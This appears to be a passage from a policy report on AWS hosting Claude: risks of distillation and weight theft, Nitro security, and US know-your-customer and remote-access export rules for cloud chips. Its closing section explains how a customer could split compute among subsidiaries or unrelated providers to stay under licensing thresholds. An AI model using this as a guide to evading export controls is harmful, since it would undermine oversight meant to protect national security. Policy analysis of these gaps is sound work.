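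So cloud services probably helped, at least by giving the companies an alternative. This doesn't show how much copying went through cloud services, or that any went through AWS.

Bedrock's privacy rules would also have made it harder for Anthropic to spot a campaign there. Anthropic caught one company, MiniMax, while its campaign was still running, and watched it move nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. If MiniMax's prompts had gone through Bedrock, Anthropic could not have read them and would have had to rely on AWS to notice the campaign.

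AWS limits how much each customer can use. On bedrock-mantle, a customer can ask AWS for up to 500,000 output tokens a minute without further approval from Anthropic. That is 720 million tokens a day, a lot of training data, and a reseller with many accounts could presumably collect more. The 30-day storage of Fable traffic gives AWS a better chance of noticing this kind of collection, but it doesn't cover most older models.

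### Are the weights safe on AWS's machines?

AWS owns the machines that hold Claude's weights, and on Bedrock it also operates the model. Someone who stole the weights could run Claude directly and would not need to distill it, which means training another model on its outputs.

AWS's main answer is its Nitro System, a set of custom chips and software that takes over networking, storage and security from a server's main processor. AWS says Nitro gives its staff no way to log in to these servers or read a customer's memory, and limits them to a small set of logged maintenance commands. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023 and found no gaps that would undermine these claims. This is good evidence that Nitro protects against a curious or careless employee, but weaker evidence that it protects against someone who can tamper with the hardware or change the Nitro software.

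Anthropic first applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The standard is meant to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate espionage teams from stealing model weights, but not the most capable state attackers or "sophisticated insiders". One of its measures limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which makes theft harder because the files are so large.

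Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in November 2025 that Anthropic was probably violating its own security standard. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have physical access to machines that hold Claude's weights, and all three compete with Anthropic. Habryka argued that if the standard covers corporate espionage teams, it should cover teams at these companies, and that Anthropic probably couldn't stop them. Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, replied that a May 2025 revision had already excluded sophisticated insiders from the standard. On this reading, a cloud company's own staff can count as insiders.

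Clinton's reply mostly answers the charge that Anthropic broke its promise. It gives much less reason to think the weights are safe, since a threat left out of a standard still exists. Amazon seems unlikely to order a theft, because its stake in Anthropic would lose much of its value if anyone found out. That loss would not deter a rogue employee or one working for a foreign government, and Anthropic depends heavily on AWS's own security to stop such a person.

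### Amazon's own safety framework

Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, published in February 2025, sets thresholds for three dangerous capabilities: helping make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, helping with serious cyberattacks, and automating AI research. Amazon promises not to release a model that exceeds a threshold without suitable safeguards.

The promise covers only models that Amazon develops, not Claude or OpenAI's models on Bedrock. Anthropic and OpenAI test their models under their own rules, and AWS adds the access checks and monitoring described above. Amazon could extend its thresholds to every model it hosts, but it would then have to test its suppliers' models itself or rely on the suppliers' results. It would also be judging products that compete with its own.

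Bedrock's controls don't cover every use of Amazon's own models either. Customers can download one of them, Ergo, and run it on their own machines, where AWS can't monitor it or switch it off.

### The dispute with the Defense Department

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department responded by labeling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened to bar military contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Amazon said AWS customers could keep using Claude for all other work.

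Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California blocked the government's measures in March. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under procurement law while it heard the case. That ruling left the restriction on defense work in place but did not stop AWS from selling Claude to other customers.

Anthropic's documentation still recommends Bedrock to organizations that need Impact Level 4 or 5, the Defense Department's security levels for sensitive unclassified data. This recommendation doesn't show that the department has resumed using Claude.

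## Know-your-customer and remote-access rules for cloud compute

For years after the United States restricted sales of AI chips to China, Chinese companies could still legally rent the same chips, such as the Nvidia H100, from AWS and other cloud providers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, had concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export. It took the same view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (Wiley, 2026). The customer uses the chip remotely, and the chip stays in the provider's building. The distinction between renting and buying mattered little until October 2022, when BIS began to restrict advanced AI chips.

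In August 2024 Reuters reviewed Chinese public tender documents and found at least eleven organizations seeking restricted American technology through cloud services, four of which named AWS. Shenzhen University had spent about $28,000, through a Chinese intermediary, on an AWS account with access to Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. At AWS's list price at the time, about $98 an hour, that amount would rent one server with eight H100s for about twelve days. Renting the chips was legal, and AWS said it complied with American law. The $28,000 is too little to train a large model, but private companies don't publish tenders, so the search would have missed the biggest customers.

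*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August 2026 a US agency was mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, had drawn attention to the practice.

### Cloud providers as a checkpoint

In 2023, AI policy researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the government use cloud providers to oversee the most powerful AI. Their know-your-customer (KYC) rule would require providers to establish who a customer is, and who owns it, before or while serving it. Banks have followed such rules for decades. The proposed rule would apply only to customers renting very large amounts of compute, and providers would report high-risk customers to the government.

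Cloud rentals are easier to control than chip exports because a provider can end a rental the same day, while a seller loses control of a chip once it ships. The provider also knows how many chips a customer is using and for how long, because it bills for them. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the hours used gives an upper limit on the size of a training run, without anyone reading the customer's data. In a longer 2024 paper, Heim, Egan and colleagues added that providers could secure the models on their machines, keep records, check customers' claims about their work and cut off those who break the rules.

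A cloud provider can see how much compute a customer uses but little about its purpose. AWS's Nitro System prevents AWS staff from accessing customers' memory, which also prevents them from checking whether a rented cluster is training a weather model or a hacking tool. Patterns in power use and network traffic might help distinguish training from inference, though a customer could probably disguise them.

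A cloud provider also can't do anything about chips it doesn't run. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is about 50% more than AWS's New Carlisle campus.

### The identity checks proposed in 2024

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for American providers of infrastructure as a service. The rule was based on two presidential orders. Donald Trump signed the first in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers anonymously. Joe Biden's October 2023 order on AI added a requirement to report large training runs.

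Each provider would have had to run a customer identification program that collected a foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email, phone number and internet addresses. If the customer was a company, the provider would also have had to identify its "beneficial owners", the individuals who owned at least 25 percent of it or had substantial control over it. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to do the same.

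The proposal would also have required cloud providers to report whenever a foreign customer used their machines to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Biden's order had set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations and a minimum cluster size. Providers would have had 15 days to tell Commerce who the customer was and give details of the training run.

AWS objected in its 2024 comments that the rule would fail to achieve its aim and would push customers to foreign providers. Both objections have some merit, because a competent hacker can use a stolen identity or a front company, while an honest customer in Germany would have to hand over documents and may find a European provider easier to use. Industry groups had raised concerns about cost and conflicts with foreign privacy law since Commerce first consulted on the idea in 2021. The rule also raised a domestic privacy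 problem, since a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without checking everyone.

Supporters could point to banking, where identity checks slow crime and leave a trail for investigators even though criminals also use front companies there. The Commerce Department had offered to exempt providers with their own good programs to deter abuse. AWS's argument about foreign rivals was stronger against checks on every small account than against reports on the largest training runs, because few foreign clouds could have supplied the computing for a run of 10^26 operations in 2024, and those that could would mostly have needed American chips.

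Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before Commerce had finished the rule. The revocation removed the basis for the training reports, but Trump left his own 2021 order in place, so Commerce could still require the identity checks. No final rule appears to have followed.

### Two other attempts to close the gap

The Biden administration tried again in its last week with the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) revised the controls on advanced chips and added a control on the private weights of the most advanced closed models. Under one of its license exceptions, a buyer had to certify that it would not transfer the chips outside 18 listed places, and renting out access counted as a transfer, according to JD Supra. For shipments equivalent to more than about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the certificate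 before the first export.

Under the rule, a large American cloud company such as AWS that wanted general permission to install chips abroad would have had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside a group of close allies. AWS might also have needed licenses to hold Claude's weights in some of its foreign data centers. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it, including the control on weights, in November 2026.

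The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would let BIS regulate remote access to a controlled chip the way it regulates the chip's export. The House passed a first version in September 2024, but the Senate never took it up. The House passed a second version by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate.

The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that four attempts in Congress to close the cloud gap had failed within about a year, after more than 100 lobbyists for technology companies and their trade associations had lobbied on them. That count covers the whole industry. Lobbying disclosures list the bills a company worked on but not which side it took, so they are poor evidence of what Amazon wanted.

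In January 2026, BIS also began using export licenses to regulate remote access to chips. A rule in the Federal Register required applicants for certain chip licenses to show that the recipient would screen its customers and block unauthorized remote access. Applicants also had to list any remote users who were located in China, Russia or six other places, or whose ultimate parent was.

### The rule in force since November 19, 2026

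BIS issued a broader rule in November 2026. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The title refers to ordinary AI chips, because a presidential order has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in such documents. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, praised the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

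The rule still regulates the movement and use of chips, so it controls remote access less directly than AIAIAI.FYI suggests in describing it as treating remote access as an export. Anyone who exports an advanced AI chip, or moves it between or within foreign countries, needs a license if they know it will go into a data center that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The requirement also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. BIS decides on applications case by case. Wiley notes that the rule narrows the 2009 opinion without quite overturning it.

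"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers it processes, taking whichever format gives the highest result. At its 8-bit speed, an H100 has a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. Amazon's own chips are powerful enough to fall under the same controls, and the speeds given earlier for Trainium produce these results:

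| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to pass 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
| Trainium2 | 10,672 | 1,125 |
| Trainium3 | 20,136 | 596 |

Four full Trainium3 UltraServers, with 144 chips each, would be just under the threshold. New Carlisle has 818,000 H100-equivalents, more than a thousand times the threshold.

A cluster of 758 H100s is tiny by the standards of a leading lab. Running at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, the chips would need more than ten years to reach the 10^26 operations in Biden's order. But the threshold is based on the number of chips in use at one time, regardless of how long the customer keeps them. The Chinese lab DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, with 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which have the same processing speed as the H100. A customer with 757 of them would need about five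 months. A customer could therefore stay under the threshold and still train a model that was impressive two years ago, though not one that would compete with the best today.

The rule can also cover chips shipped before November 2026. If a foreign data center later starts serving these companies above the threshold, its owner or operator may need a license for the change of use, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Data centers that were already serving them have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be among the main issues.

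### Data centers inside the United States

Sources differ on where the rule applies. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) reads the rule as covering data centers anywhere. The rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), refers to "overseas data centers" in its summary but to data centers "wherever located" in its explanation.

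The narrower reading, that the rule covers only data centers outside the United States, is probably right. The rule requires a license only for an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, which the export regulations define as a change in an item's use or user within the same *foreign* country. None of these happens when AWS installs a chip in Indiana and rents it to a Chinese company. On this reading, "wherever located" means that the rule doesn't depend on which foreign country the data center is in. This fits the BIS announcement, which describes the target as data centers "in third countries".

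If so, the rule leaves out most of what AWS has built for AI. A Chinese company could apparently rent several thousand H100s from AWS in Virginia without a license under this rule, while the same rental in Singapore would require one. Other controls, such as those on helping foreign military intelligence, might still apply. The 2024 proposal would have covered the Virginia rental.

| | Proposal of January 2024 | Rule of November 2026 |
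|---|---|---|
| Data centers | Those of American cloud providers | Those abroad, on the likelier reading |
| Customers | All foreign customers | Companies from arms-embargoed countries and Macau |
| Ownership test | Individuals with 25 percent or substantial control | Location of headquarters and ultimate parent |
| AI threshold | A large training run | More than 12 million TPP |
| What follows | A report to Commerce | A license from BIS |

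There is a reasonable case for treating American sites more lightly, because the government can get records from a company in Virginia, or order it to stop, far more easily than it can with a company in Johor. But the government must first know there is something to ask about, and this rule does not require AWS to tell it.

### What AWS has to find out

For its foreign sites, AWS needs to know where a customer has its headquarters, who its ultimate parent is and how much computing power it uses. BIS expects data centers to do "robust due diligence" on direct and indirect ownership or control. Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from a company's willful avoidance of the facts, so AWS can't protect itself by not asking. The form that AWS customers fill in to use Claude would not be enough, because it has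 no question about ownership.

AWS also has to determine which of its data centers count together toward the threshold, which applies to a single data center or to "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. AWS divides its cloud into regions, such as Singapore, each with several groups of data centers joined by fast connections, so one region looks very much like a set of linked data centers. It is less clear whether the Singapore and Malaysia regions would count together, because AWS designs its regions to run independently but connects them through its own network.

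It is also unclear whether AWS must add together the computing power that separate customers rent. Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s in Singapore, so that each is below the threshold but their total is above it. BIS refers to computing power for "an entity" in one passage and for "companies" in another. Counting customers together would be much stricter, because AWS would need to keep a running total for all such customers in a region, including small ones.

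The license requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. A shopping company can train a language model on the same chips it uses to rank products. AWS would have to take the customer's word for how it uses the chips or check the workload itself, which Nitro makes difficult.

The November rule also requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. AWS has a region in each country. Chips for companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files reports, which Stan says are monthly. AWS can therefore keep expanding there while many local rivals wait for licenses, although it still has to follow the remote-access rule. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed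 or canceled since the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI, and reports that Nvidia told partners to halt server shipments to four of the five countries.

This largely reverses the situation AWS complained about in 2024. The new controls apply wherever the chip is located, so a Chinese customer that leaves AWS for a Malaysian provider faces the same rule there, as long as the provider uses chips subject to American controls.

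### Splitting the work

A customer could try to stay under the threshold by dividing its use among subsidiaries. On paper this should fail, because the rule counts use by ultimate parent, so two subsidiaries of one Chinese company are counted together. Renting through an intermediary, as Shenzhen University did, should also fail, because the rule covers indirect access and computing power supplied "to or for" a company. Catching either one depends on the provider tracing the ownership or noticing who the real user is. A company that moves its headquarters to Singapore and has no Chinese parent may fall outside the test altogether, even with the same founder, staff and investors.

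Dividing the work among unrelated providers is harder to detect. A customer using 700 H100s at each of three providers would have nearly three times the threshold, and each provider would see only its own part. The provision on linked data centers might apply if the customer joined the sites into one system, but each provider would first have to learn about the others. BIS would have no applications to compare either, since no provider would apply for a license.

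Training is hard to split among cloud providers because connections between different companies' data centers are far slower than those inside one building. Researchers have trained models across distant sites by exchanging updates less often, but this takes more engineering and usually reduces efficiency somewhat. Inference is easy to split because each copy of a model can answer requests on its own. The stage of reinforcement learning in which the model generates its attempts is also easy to split. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to move their training to China and keep running models overseas. That overseas inference is the work they could most easily spread among providers in amounts too small to need a license.
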